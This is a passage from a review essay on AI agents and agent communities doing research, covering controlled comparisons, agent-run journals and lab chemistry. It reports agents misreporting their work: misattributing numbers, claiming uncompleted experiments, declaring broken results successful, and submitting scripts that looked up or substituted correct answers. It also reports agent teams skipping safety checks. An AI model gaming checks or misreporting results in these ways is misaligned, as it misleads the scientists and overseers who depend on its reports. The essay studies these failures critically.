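Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked whether the agents were inventing their results. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and tried to trace each one to the agent's files. After setting aside numbers that weren't results, they found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run, and the other 6 didn't appear at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

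In one paper, the agent reported the older method's score as that of its new method. In another, the supposed average of three runs came from a single run. One agent's figure for extra computing operations matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

This is more encouraging than fabrication, because software can fix much of it by copying numbers into the paper directly from labelled result files. But it may mislead readers just as much. A chemist who reads that a new catalyst gives a 78% yield will make the wrong decision if the old catalyst produced that yield, even if the number is real.

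The diagnosis also covers only part of the problem. The sample left out whole numbers, so it couldn't include a claim that an experiment was repeated ten times when the logs record only nine. Lee and colleagues' judge found that half of all the papers claimed work that hadn't been completed, and a misplaced number can't explain most of those claims.

Misplaced numbers are hard to catch automatically. Searching an agent's files for the reported value is almost useless, because the value is usually there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the result files. When it certified a number, it was right in 78 of 85 cases, but it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it checked. Most of the rest were correct too, so failing this check is not evidence of an error.

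They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human checkers. It recognised nearly all the properly supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. Reviewer agents in a community would face the same task, often with less evidence. If they accept misplaced numbers at a similar rate, some will enter the shared library, and later agents will build on them.

### Failure on questions that people chose

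Scientists chose all 15 directions and thought that good work on them would be worth publishing, so bad questions can't explain the agents' failures here. Even much stronger agents have trouble with the work that comes after the hypothesis, which means the weakness is not confined to hypothesis generation, where Cyber Academia's developers placed it.

About half of the tasks, however, were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum calculation can tolerate before its answer becomes useless. An agent has to decide which experiments would settle such a question, and that takes some of the same skill as forming a hypothesis. But many of the faults had nothing to do with creativity. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320.

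Smaller tests have found similar problems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous machine-learning research with 2025 models. Three failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The agents tended to replace the planned method with a simpler one when they met a technical obstacle, and they announced success even when the results were plainly broken. The fourth attempt led to a paper at a conference for AI-written research, after people had chosen the idea and toned down the claims.

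In another test that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions. The agents handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the submissions' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

The integrity problem may not last long. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity requirements, and its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90.4%. The improvement on the follow-up requirements was smaller, from 66.8% to 80.0%. Agents that report their work honestly could still fall short of the scientist's standard. Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 passed on integrity, but none of those 11 fully met that standard.

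## Controlled comparisons of agent groups with single agents

Lee and colleagues tested agents on scientists' own questions, but each agent worked alone, and other agents might have caught some of its mistakes. To find out whether a community adds anything, researchers have to compare it with a single agent that has the same resources. In comparisons so far, groups did better on some tasks and much worse on others. Almost all of those tasks came with a fixed score, so the results provide little evidence about choosing new questions.

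### Matching the budgets

Ten agents make ten times as many attempts as one. Suppose one agent has a 20% chance of finding a better catalyst in a day of simulations. If ten agents work without communicating, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. A single agent that starts afresh ten times has the same chance, so if a group of ten succeeds 89% of the time, its discussions and reviews have added nothing. A comparison at matched compute gives the group and the single agent the same computing budget, so any difference has to come from how the agents are organised.

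A comparison can match several budgets, including tokens (the units of text the models read and write), the number of experiments, hours and money. A group can do better than a single agent on one budget and worse on another. The number of experiments probably matters most in a laboratory where each run takes a day, while tokens are the fairer measure for work that needs only a language model.

### Nine agents against one in AutoScientists

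*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), first released in May and revised in November, matched the number of experiments. Its standard group has six agents that run experiments and three analysts that propose them, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has no planner. The agents post research directions on a shared forum, criticise one another's suggestions and vote on when to stop talking. One analyst then records the resulting teams and their directions.

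The analysts look for settings that nobody has varied and rank directions by how much earlier experiments changed the score. At least one of every two proposals must be bold, unless the analyst explains publicly why no bold option exists. Every agent can see every result. Failures go into a register of dead ends, and anyone who wants to retry one must explain what is different. If a team's recent experiments bring no improvement, the discussion reopens and the agents can merge, split or drop teams.

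Because all the agents build on the best program so far, one lucky measurement could mislead the whole group. A small improvement therefore counts only if a second run confirms it.

The single agent was Autoresearch, an existing program that proposes and tests one change after another. In the first task, each experiment changed the code for training a small language model and ran it for five minutes. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the trained model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Both started at 0.998. The group took 34 experiments to reach about 0.978, and the single agent took 65.

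This apparently large advantage comes from one run of each. After 50 experiments, the group was at 0.9777 and the single agent at 0.9790. The gap of 0.0013 is within the 0.0015 that Gao and colleagues treat as possible noise. The single agent's longer run ended at 0.9773, marginally better than the group's. One of the group's two repeat runs never reached 0.978 in 64 experiments.

The second test gave clearer results. The group and the single agent both started from the group's program at 0.9777, with the same list of dead ends. The group accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting program, but the total gain is far larger than the noise. The group's first improvement changed the order of a normalisation step, a change the single agent never proposed. This is the result expected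 from the theoretical argument for groups, although each arrangement was again run only once.

The best evidence comes from a protein task, because Gao and colleagues ran it three times with agent groups and three times with single agents. The task was to predict how mutations in the coronavirus spike protein affect its binding to human cells, and the score was the rank correlation between predictions and measurements. Both the groups and the single agents started from Kermut, a strong published method. The groups averaged 0.838 and the single agents 0.809, and the worst group run beat the best single-agent run. Both learned to give Kermut more sources of evidence, but only the groups also found that rescaling the measurements before fitting them helped.

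Without further tuning, the best group's method then achieved an average correlation of 0.700 across all 217 datasets in ProteinGym, a collection of protein measurements, compared with 0.657 for Kermut. The method therefore works on more than one protein, but this comparison did not include the single agent's method.

The groups used more tokens than the single agents, though within the same order of magnitude. The difference might not matter to a chemist who pays for every robot run. But a single agent might have done just as well if it had used the extra tokens to write and criticise several proposals before each experiment.

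### How much of the gain needs a community

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the group to see which ones mattered. Six agents that shared nothing and ran 50 language-model experiments between them reached 0.9833, clearly worse than the single agent. Five of the six found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and none could build on the others' later improvements. When the number of experiments is fixed, dividing a search among isolated agents can produce a worse result than leaving it to one agent.

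The group reached 0.9814 when its agents shared results without discussing them. When it could not reorganise its original teams, it reached 0.9794, about the same as the single agent. Only the full group did slightly better than the single agent.

Yet two agents, one analyst and one experimenter, did as well as nine, also reaching 0.9777, while a group of 14 reached only 0.9821. In a version of the spike-protein task that started without Kermut, two agents scored 0.874, nine scored 0.670 and 14 scored 0.506. On a third task, predicting whether drugs block a heart channel, nine agents did best. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having different agents propose and run experiments, which takes only two agents.

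Token use also limits the size of a group. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in software development, the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, then rose as the group grew. This figure does not measure the quality of the software.

### Shared papers and reviews

The studies above gave agents a number to improve. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) gave 16 agents data on three cancers without a specific research question. The agents, which all ran on GPT-4o and formed a network called ASCollab, were asked only to look for findings that were novel, well supported and significant.

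In each of 40 rounds, every agent wrote a report, alone or with collaborators it invited. Two other agents reviewed each report without knowing who wrote it, and a separate agent compared related reports. The best half of the reports entered a shared archive that later reports could cite. A register recorded each agent's expertise, accepted reports and citations.

The control was a set of independent agents with the same computing budget but no archive or register. A cancer expert rated the 25 top-scoring reports from each arrangement and judged the network's findings to be more novel and of higher quality. The network's top 25 contained no duplicates, but almost half of the independent agents' top findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to filter them to get 25 different ones.

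This is good evidence that agents repeat themselves less when they can see what others have done. It is weaker evidence that review and reputation help, because the control lacked the archive, the register and collaboration all at once. A shared list of topics already taken might have removed most of the duplication. GPT-4o is also an older chat model, and Bao and colleagues found that such models repeat themselves more than reasoning models do.

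The ratings come from one expert, and nobody tested the findings in a laboratory. A few findings gained outside support. For example, the agents proposed a glucose transporter as a treatment target in pancreatic cancer, and other researchers independently reported a link between the transporter and the disease in July 2025, after the model's training data ended. But 16 agents working for 40 rounds write 640 reports, so a few matches with later papers aren't very surprising.

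In an earlier study, *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a preprint server where groups of agents, called laboratories, could upload and search papers. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt a small model to solve 500 mathematics problems with known answers. While writing 40 papers, one laboratory with access to its own earlier work raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%, a bigger improvement than laboratories without such access made.

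Picking the best of many methods on the same 500 problems overstates the gain, but the winning method also raised scores on other tests by 3.3% on average. Three laboratories sharing papers scored slightly higher, at about 79.8%, and got there sooner. They also used more computing, so the additional 1.6 points may have come from making more attempts.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

The widest comparison is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which in its later version covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It gives every arrangement the same tools and the same total number of reasoning tokens. Besides the single agent, there are four kinds of group:

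- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
- A centralised group has an orchestrator that assigns work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

The table shows the average share of tasks completed by the single agent and by the best kind of group.

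| Task | Single agent | Best group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

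Across all the groups, the average change was −0.3%. Groups did better at financial analysis because the work divides well, and one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the last, and the groups wasted tokens dividing up work that one agent could do in three turns. Independent agents did worst there, scoring 70% below the single agent.

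Agents can easily divide some research tasks, such as searching the literature on twenty catalysts. Following up a surprising yield is harder to divide because the second experiment depends on the result of the first.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because office work is an exception and the statistical term behind the threshold weakened under their stricter checks.

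They report that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised groups. These figures estimate, from the agents' records, the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents. Centralised groups failed 54%. Central checking therefore roughly cancelled the harm done by splitting the work, but on average it did not make groups better than one agent.

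Mixing models did not help much. In a small trial on web research, centralised groups of mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse than groups using only the stronger model, while mixed decentralised groups did 2 points better. Since many of the mixtures included weaker models, the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from combining equally good models that make different errors.

The budgets were also tiny for research. An average trial used 4,800 reasoning tokens, or about 900 words for each of four agents. Coordination takes up a large share of a budget that small, but it might take up much less in a project that runs for days.

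### Agents that leave the checking to others

Agents in a team may also check less than they would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and by about 1 to 5 points with the two weakest. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap between teams and single agents was smallest with Mythos Preview.

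Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice the missed patients or to try to fix the problem. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The LLM that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have inflated that share. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the recommender.

Peer review and group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification first.

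The tasks were in software and consulting, all the models were Claude, and the main measure was how a team traded safety against cost. A research group that divides its work could still easily have the same problem. One agent might simulate a reactor correctly and another might plot the yields correctly, while neither checks that the plotted yields belong to the new catalyst. Making one agent responsible for rerunning the whole analysis would take little extra work, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this on research tasks.

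### Fixed scores and new questions

| Study | Task | Verifier | Control | Budget match | Effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Train a language model | Prediction of unseen text | Single agent | Experiments, not tokens | No clear gain after 50 experiments; 7 later improvements against 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Predict protein binding | Laboratory measurements | Single agent | Experiments, not tokens | 0.838 against 0.809 |
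| Liu and colleagues (ASCollab) | Find anything of interest in cancer data | One expert's ratings | Independent agents | Computing | More novel, better and less repetitive findings |
| Schmidgall and Moor | Improve prompts for mathematics | Known answers | No access to earlier papers; one laboratory | Not matched for three laboratories | Bigger gains with access; slightly more with three laboratories |
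| Kim and colleagues | Six sets of practical tasks | Benchmark scoring | Single agent | Tokens | From −70% to +80.8%, average −0.3% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Software and consulting | Test data; LLM judge | Single agent | Not matched | Less checking, and less safe results in most tests |

When a task has a reliable score, a group of agents that share results can find improvements that a single agent misses. The protein runs are the best evidence of this. The advantage depends heavily on the task, and two agents may be enough to get it.

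Only ASCollab's agents chose their own questions, but its verifier, one expert's ratings, was among the weakest in the table. *HypoEvolve* (2026) uses a less subjective check. Its agents propose drug targets for 34 types of cancer, and the targets are scored against two outside databases, one on whether cancer cells depend on them and the other on their known links to disease. With the number of hypotheses fixed, building each new generation from the highest-scoring ones improved the results on both databases. But people set the goal of repurposing drugs, and a target that nobody has connected with the disease will tend to score low in a database of known links.

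Asaria and colleagues plan to compare their society with a swarm and a planner on equal budgets. LLM reviewers will score the papers, and people will read those that score above a threshold. This will show which arrangement writes papers that reviewers like, but not which asks better questions about the world. The planned measure of how varied the funded topics are should also reveal herding. To compare the quality of the questions, a group and a single agent could each study one reaction without being given a question, using the same number of tokens and laboratory runs. An outside laboratory would then test the best five hypotheses from each without knowing where they came from, and a prior-art search would remove any that were already known.

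## What running agent communities have produced

Most of the controlled comparisons gave agents a fixed metric to improve. A few projects have instead given large groups of agents a broad topic and let them publish what they found. These communities have written hundreds of well-documented studies, mostly about language models, but introduced few new ideas. Their most interesting finding is a way to train language models with less computation, but the agents that tested it still disagree about it.

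### An early conference for AI-led papers

In October 2025, the online conference Agents4Science invited papers from any field, as long as an AI was the first author and had done much of the work. The entrants were people working with AI, mostly general-purpose models, so the conference was not yet a community of agents. Most journals banned AI co-authors at the time, but Agents4Science required every entrant to disclose what the AI had done.

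*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions. Three LLM reviewers scored the 253 complete papers, human experts read the 79 highest-scoring ones, and the organisers accepted 48. An automated check flagged possibly invented references in more than half of the complete papers.

Entrants estimated the AI's share of the work on the hypothesis, experiment, analysis and writing. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23% of submissions, but in only 15% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to have more human involvement, but the evidence is weak. Their percentages imply that about 7 of 59 papers made almost entirely by AI were accepted (12%), compared with about 21% of the others, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. Papers in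 which AI did at least half the work at every stage did about as well as the rest, making up 57% of submissions and 55% of acceptances.

People contributed most to the hypotheses and experiments, and least to the analysis and writing. Opinions differed on whether AI could have supplied the ideas too. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed submissions, calls the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". But one of the three top papers began as a suggestion from ChatGPT, after Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, described the kinds of problems the company deals with and asked for ideas.

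### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

The largest experiment so far, A Society of AI Scientists, ran for twelve weeks and ended in November 2026. Its agents shared a preprint server and a chat system. It grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, all run by people (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Together, the laboratories had 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models. The agents published 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created themselves.

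Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the project at alphaXiv, a company that runs a site for discussing scientific papers. The project is a much larger version of the preprint server that Schmidgall and Moor built for agents in 2025.

The human operators chose the research topics and provided the hardware and budgets. They were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. If all 35 teams kept to this rule, the agents did nearly all the work within each topic, including choosing the specific question. But the operators share responsibility for how important the results are, because that depends partly on the topic.

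*936 AI agents ran their own scientific community for three months*, a Hebrew article by Blizovsky (2026), reports that the community's topics included solar physics and checks of medical studies. In most of the experiments, however, agents trained or tested open language models with at most 14 billion parameters. These models are cheap to run, so agents could check results by running code. A community of chemists would have no equally cheap way to check a reaction.

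Each study came with its code and raw data, and the organisers have released the whole archive, including reviews and chat logs. A ledger links 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Readers can open a number's file and see which experiment it belongs to, which is a good defence against the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in papers by single agents.

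### Corrections and negative results

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of posting the original claim.

The agents also reported many failures, and only 22.6% of their studies supported the main hypothesis. Once the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. It is encouraging that agents will report failure when they are rewarded for it, because agents in the Crucible chemistry tests had kept submitting molecules for tasks with no valid answer.

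The agents often misinterpreted null results. Maier reports that 552 abstracts contained null results, and 68% of these treated the lack of statistical significance as proof of no effect. Suppose a chemist runs a reaction three times with an additive and three times without it. The average yields are 75% and 70%, and yields typically vary by 5 points from run to run. The difference is not significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The chemist should do more runs, but many of these agents would have concluded that the additive has no effect.

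Some agents mistook equipment faults for discoveries. One plot appeared to show a "collapse" of self-improvement, but the data behind it were thousands of error messages from a server that was limiting requests.

### A journal run by agents

In the last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor and a panel of LLM referees that read only the text of each paper. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

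At one point the referees stopped because the journal's credit had run out. The editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- One program was supposed to verify answers but looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

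Within a hundred seconds of the editor posting a warning, another agent had checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into the test, and withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, its method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A referee who reads only the paper is unlikely to find faults like these, because the paper describes what the code was meant to do. The agents' own audits could miss them too, because the agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files. They reproduced every claim they tested. But if a script replaces wrong answers with right ones, its output file contains the replacements, and an audit that starts from that file will confirm the result.

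### What the text-only referees could and could not do

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones, because these openly disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

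With these error rates, an objection is almost useless for deciding which papers to reject. If half the drafts sent to a journal had a hidden flaw, an objection would raise the chance that a particular draft had one from 50% to only 52%, and the absence of an objection would lower it to 45%. Sixteen pairs of drafts is a small sample, and a disclosed weakness may still be a good reason to reject a paper. Even so, the referees were clearly poor at judging whether an author had dealt with a problem honestly.

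The referees' criticisms were much more useful as a list of things to check. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the papers' data. These checks overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees considered major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they considered minor (20%). The referees therefore had some ability to judge which criticisms were serious, but their ratings weren't reliable enough to justify ignoring the minor ones.

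This suggests that a sensible review process would have text-only referees raise doubts, at a cost of a few cents, and another agent settle them by running code. This works only when there is something to run, so it can't replace a missing laboratory experiment. Reviewers that run code can also share the author's blind spots, because many of the agents ran on the same families of models.

### The comparison with 202 human preprints

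To find out how good the agents' papers were, the organisers compared them with 202 matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts, with author details removed, on a 10-point scale.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims match the strength of the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
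| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than the humans', but according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly, but not significantly, lower than the human preprints. The high scores are therefore better evidence for that pipeline than for letting hundreds of agents organise themselves.

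The Gemini judges also saw only text, so their scores for rigour are hard to trust, because a paper can describe careful controls while its code looks up the answers. The organisers tested 21 other set-ups in which an LLM judged text alone or did something similar, and all of them failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. The score for claim calibration is especially doubtful, because the agents' journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Perhaps human preprints exaggerate even more, or the judges gave the agents credit for sounding cautious.

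The novelty result is easier to believe, even though the gap is small. If the Gemini models had the same bias towards AI ideas that Bao and colleagues found in LLM judges, the agents' papers were further behind than their scores show.

### The comparison on continual learning

The second comparison counted new contributions instead of scoring novelty. It covered the agents' largest line of research, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new material without making it forget what it already knows. The organisers compared the agents' 125 core studies on this problem with 166 papers that leading machine-learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

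| | Agents' studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method tested | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem, using a test environment the agents had built themselves. For example, an agent might show that its small model forgets one task while learning another, but not suggest how to prevent this. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

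The comparison is unfair to the agents, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody selected the agents' studies that way. But the selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If only 20% of the papers people wrote had introduced something new, conferences would have had to accept those papers at 36 times the rate of the rest for 90% of accepted papers to be new. If the true figure were 60%, six times the rate would have been enough. People were therefore probably more inventive than the agents, though by less than the table suggests.

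The agents' instructions and rewards may also have limited what they produced. The operators chose the topics, and some may have wanted replications. A community that gives equal credit for negative results makes it easy to earn credit by testing one small idea after another. A fairer test would ask agents and doctoral students to develop a new method, give both the same computing budget, and count every attempt, including failures.

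The two comparisons seem to disagree, since the first found a small difference in novelty and the second a very large one. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of human papers. Many ordinary preprints are not very original either, so the agents' papers look nearly as original beside them. Counting contributions is also a stricter test than scoring novelty, because a study can seem novel to an LLM judge without offering anything another researcher could use.

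The 20% still amounts to 25 studies that introduced something new, and about 14 that beat the strongest existing method. These studies deserve more attention than the averages. If other researchers adopted even one of their methods, that would be much better evidence of discovery than a high novelty score.

### Whether the agents built on one another's work

The citations show little sign that later studies built on earlier ones. Maier reports that chains of citations, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, were no longer than in a random baseline. The agents shared a literature but don't seem to have used it to pursue problems through many steps.

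In the experiment by Schmidgall and Moor, by contrast, a laboratory with access to its earlier papers improved steadily. It had a single score to raise, so an agent could easily tell which earlier paper was worth building on. Without such a score, an agent has to judge which of hundreds of studies is both correct and promising, and these agents were poor at interpreting results.

Sharing scores can also do harm, much as in Zollman's model of human communities. In controlled trials within the society, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

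### Research City's cheaper training method

Research City, the society of researchers that Asaria and colleagues designed, is also running. By October 2026 it had about 10,000 agents, but only a few hundred were lead agents, which could propose research. The currency is credit, measured in dollars of computing. Proposals and reviews cost little and experiments are expensive, so grants largely determine what research gets done. The lead agents had submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens had been funded. After the human governor opened a call for proposals, nobody needed to intervene until the first reports arrived.

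The governor gave the city one broad direction, to improve the first stage of training language models. The agents read the literature and settled on growth, a technique that builds a large model from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch. The technique already existed, but the agents' questions about it became more precise as they worked.

One of the first laboratories to receive a grant measured a small gain from growth, which means enlarging a trained model and then training it further. In its paper, the laboratory asked whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Suppose training a large model from scratch takes 100 units of computing. If the small model takes 20 units and the grown model needs another 60 to reach the same quality, growth appears to save 40% but actually saves 20%. Another laboratory reported that the same kind of result could count for or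 against growth, depending on how the computing was counted.

The governor then wrote new calls based on these papers. In response, a laboratory that had not taken part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the computing used to train the small model as part of the grown model's total. Its grown model had 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text) than a model trained from scratch. The laboratory estimated that growing a model reached the same quality with about 30% less computing.

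The laboratory trained each kind of model three times, and the gap was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the models trained from scratch. The gap is therefore not due to luck in a single training run, though a mistake that affected every run, such as poor settings for the models trained from scratch, could still explain it. The laboratory also had not established whether the gain came from the small model's weights or from the training schedule that growth requires.

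The two headline figures imply that an ordinary model at this scale would need about 43% more computing to lower its perplexity by 17%. Such a large improvement from that much extra computing is probably typical only of small models with little training, so the saving needs testing at a larger scale before developers can rely on it.

Several other laboratories in the city, which had never exchanged messages, tested whether growth is still better when the compute used to train the small model is counted. They did not all reach the same answer, and the governor has opened another call to settle the question. For now, the 30% figure is one laboratory's result and has had no outside review.

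The disagreement is still a good sign, because the city ran tests that could contradict its best result. Other projects also reported failures. One laboratory found that widening a model late in training made it unusable, and another found that neither of its remedies for a demographic bias worked. Separately, Asaria and colleagues asked one group to prove tighter limits on a famous unknown number in combinatorics, using proofs simple enough to check by hand. The group found no such proofs and reported where each method failed.

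But the laboratories may be less independent than they appear. In one project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited that experiment's results. If something similar happened during a replication, the two laboratories' results might agree only because they came from the same data.

### How much of the work was the city's own

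Research City more plausibly formed its own question than most systems did. A person chose the field and wrote each call, but the agents chose growth and were the first to raise the problem with the accounting. Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting mattered. But the first laboratory's paper stated the problem, so a planner or a single agent that had read it might have ordered the same follow-up. Only a comparison at matched compute could show whether the grants helped.

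The review panel's scores also raise doubts about how bold the agents' proposals were. The judges for method and value gave similar scores on average, but the judge for boldness scored the same proposals about 12 points lower out of 100. That judge may be harsh, but if its scores are fair, the lead agents mostly proposed safe work, as the agents in the larger experiment on continual learning seem to have done.

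The builders also have a commercial interest in the result. Research City runs on Primus, an automated research tool from their company, Transformer Lab. According to BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus*, the company has opened access to the tool and says Primus produced 30 "Masters to PhD-level" papers in 30 days. A count of papers is weak evidence, as the 936 studies from the larger experiment show.

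### Two platforms without reported discoveries

Agent4Science, which has nearly the same name as the 2025 conference, is a social network where AI agents share papers, review them and debate. The UChicago Data Science Institute describes it as an experimental platform where people configure and direct the agents. The institute's description covers how the agents communicate but includes no scientific results.

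MoltJournal, launched by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, is a preprint server where agents write and review papers under rules that software enforces. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) explains that reviewers come from different model families where possible, and that agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor considers adequate. This requirement could help with a problem in Research City, where one small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals because agents can write them with so little effort. The design is promising, but so far it is evidence about how to run a journal, not about whether agents can make discoveries. If MoltJournal's reviewers read only the text, they may have as much trouble recognising sound papers as the referees at the Journal of Agent Research.

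## Laboratory results in chemistry and catalysis

The agent communities described so far worked almost entirely on computers. The strongest laboratory results in chemistry come from two 2026 projects at Molecule.one, a company that combines AI agents with an automated laboratory. In the first, a language model proposed an additive that raises the yield of a difficult reaction used to make drugs. In the second, AI helped devise a new way to join two carbon atoms. Both projects included a real hypothesis, but people guided the work and neither project involved an agent community.

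The companies have a commercial interest in these results. In *Research Partnerships*, Molecule.one offers to license its system, Maria, to drug companies, contract manufacturers and AI developers. Its partners in the two projects, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sell the language models.

### A coupling reaction that often fails

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the language model GPT-5.4 worked with Maria on Chan–Lam coupling. This reaction uses copper to join a ring of carbon atoms to a nitrogen atom, forming a bond found in many medicines. It combines a boronic acid, in which the ring carries a boron atom, with a compound that has a hydrogen atom on its nitrogen.

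In outline, the reaction has three steps:

1. The copper binds to the nitrogen compound and takes the ring from the boron.
2. The ring and the nitrogen join and leave the copper, which is now in a form that can't start another round.
3. An oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, restores the copper to its active form.

The project used primary sulfonamides as the nitrogen compounds. Their nitrogen is slow to react because it is attached to a sulfur atom with two oxygens, which pull electrons away from the nitrogen. Oxidation can also destroy the boronic acid by replacing its boron with an oxygen and a hydrogen. The resulting phenol can then react with more of the boronic acid and use it up.

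A good oxidant would therefore restore the copper without attacking the boronic acid. TEMPO is a candidate because it is a mild oxidant and an unusually stable radical (a molecule with an unpaired electron). Chemists already use it with copper to oxidise alcohols.

### How GPT-5.4 arrived at TEMPO

Molecule.one's chemists asked GPT-5.4 whether general strategies could improve various classes of reaction. The model generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and the chemists chose four of the highest-ranked to test in the laboratory. For the Chan–Lam proposal, they supplied the reaction and the broad goal of making it better suited to manufacturing. GPT-5.4 chose the sulfonamides and suggested the oxidants.

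GPT-5.4 reached that suggestion indirectly. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* summarises the model's reasoning in three phases. In the first, the model started with environmentally friendlier solvents, moved on to boric acid as a promoter, and then switched from ordinary amines to sulfonamides because earlier work on sulfonamides left a clearer gap. The chemists told it to keep the sulfonamides but explore other reaction conditions. In the second, it considered ligands, copper salts, bases and several other options before choosing to compare oxidants. The chemists then asked it to keep that plan and improve the details.

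GPT-5.4's plan included TEMPO to help show how the reaction works, not as the likely solution, and the summary calls it an "uncertain mechanistic probe". TEMPO was missing from the plan at the end of the second phase and returned only during the final revisions. The model's main hypothesis was that air restores the copper too slowly when there is very little of it, and that two other mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone, would help. In the laboratory, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone substantially reduced the yield.

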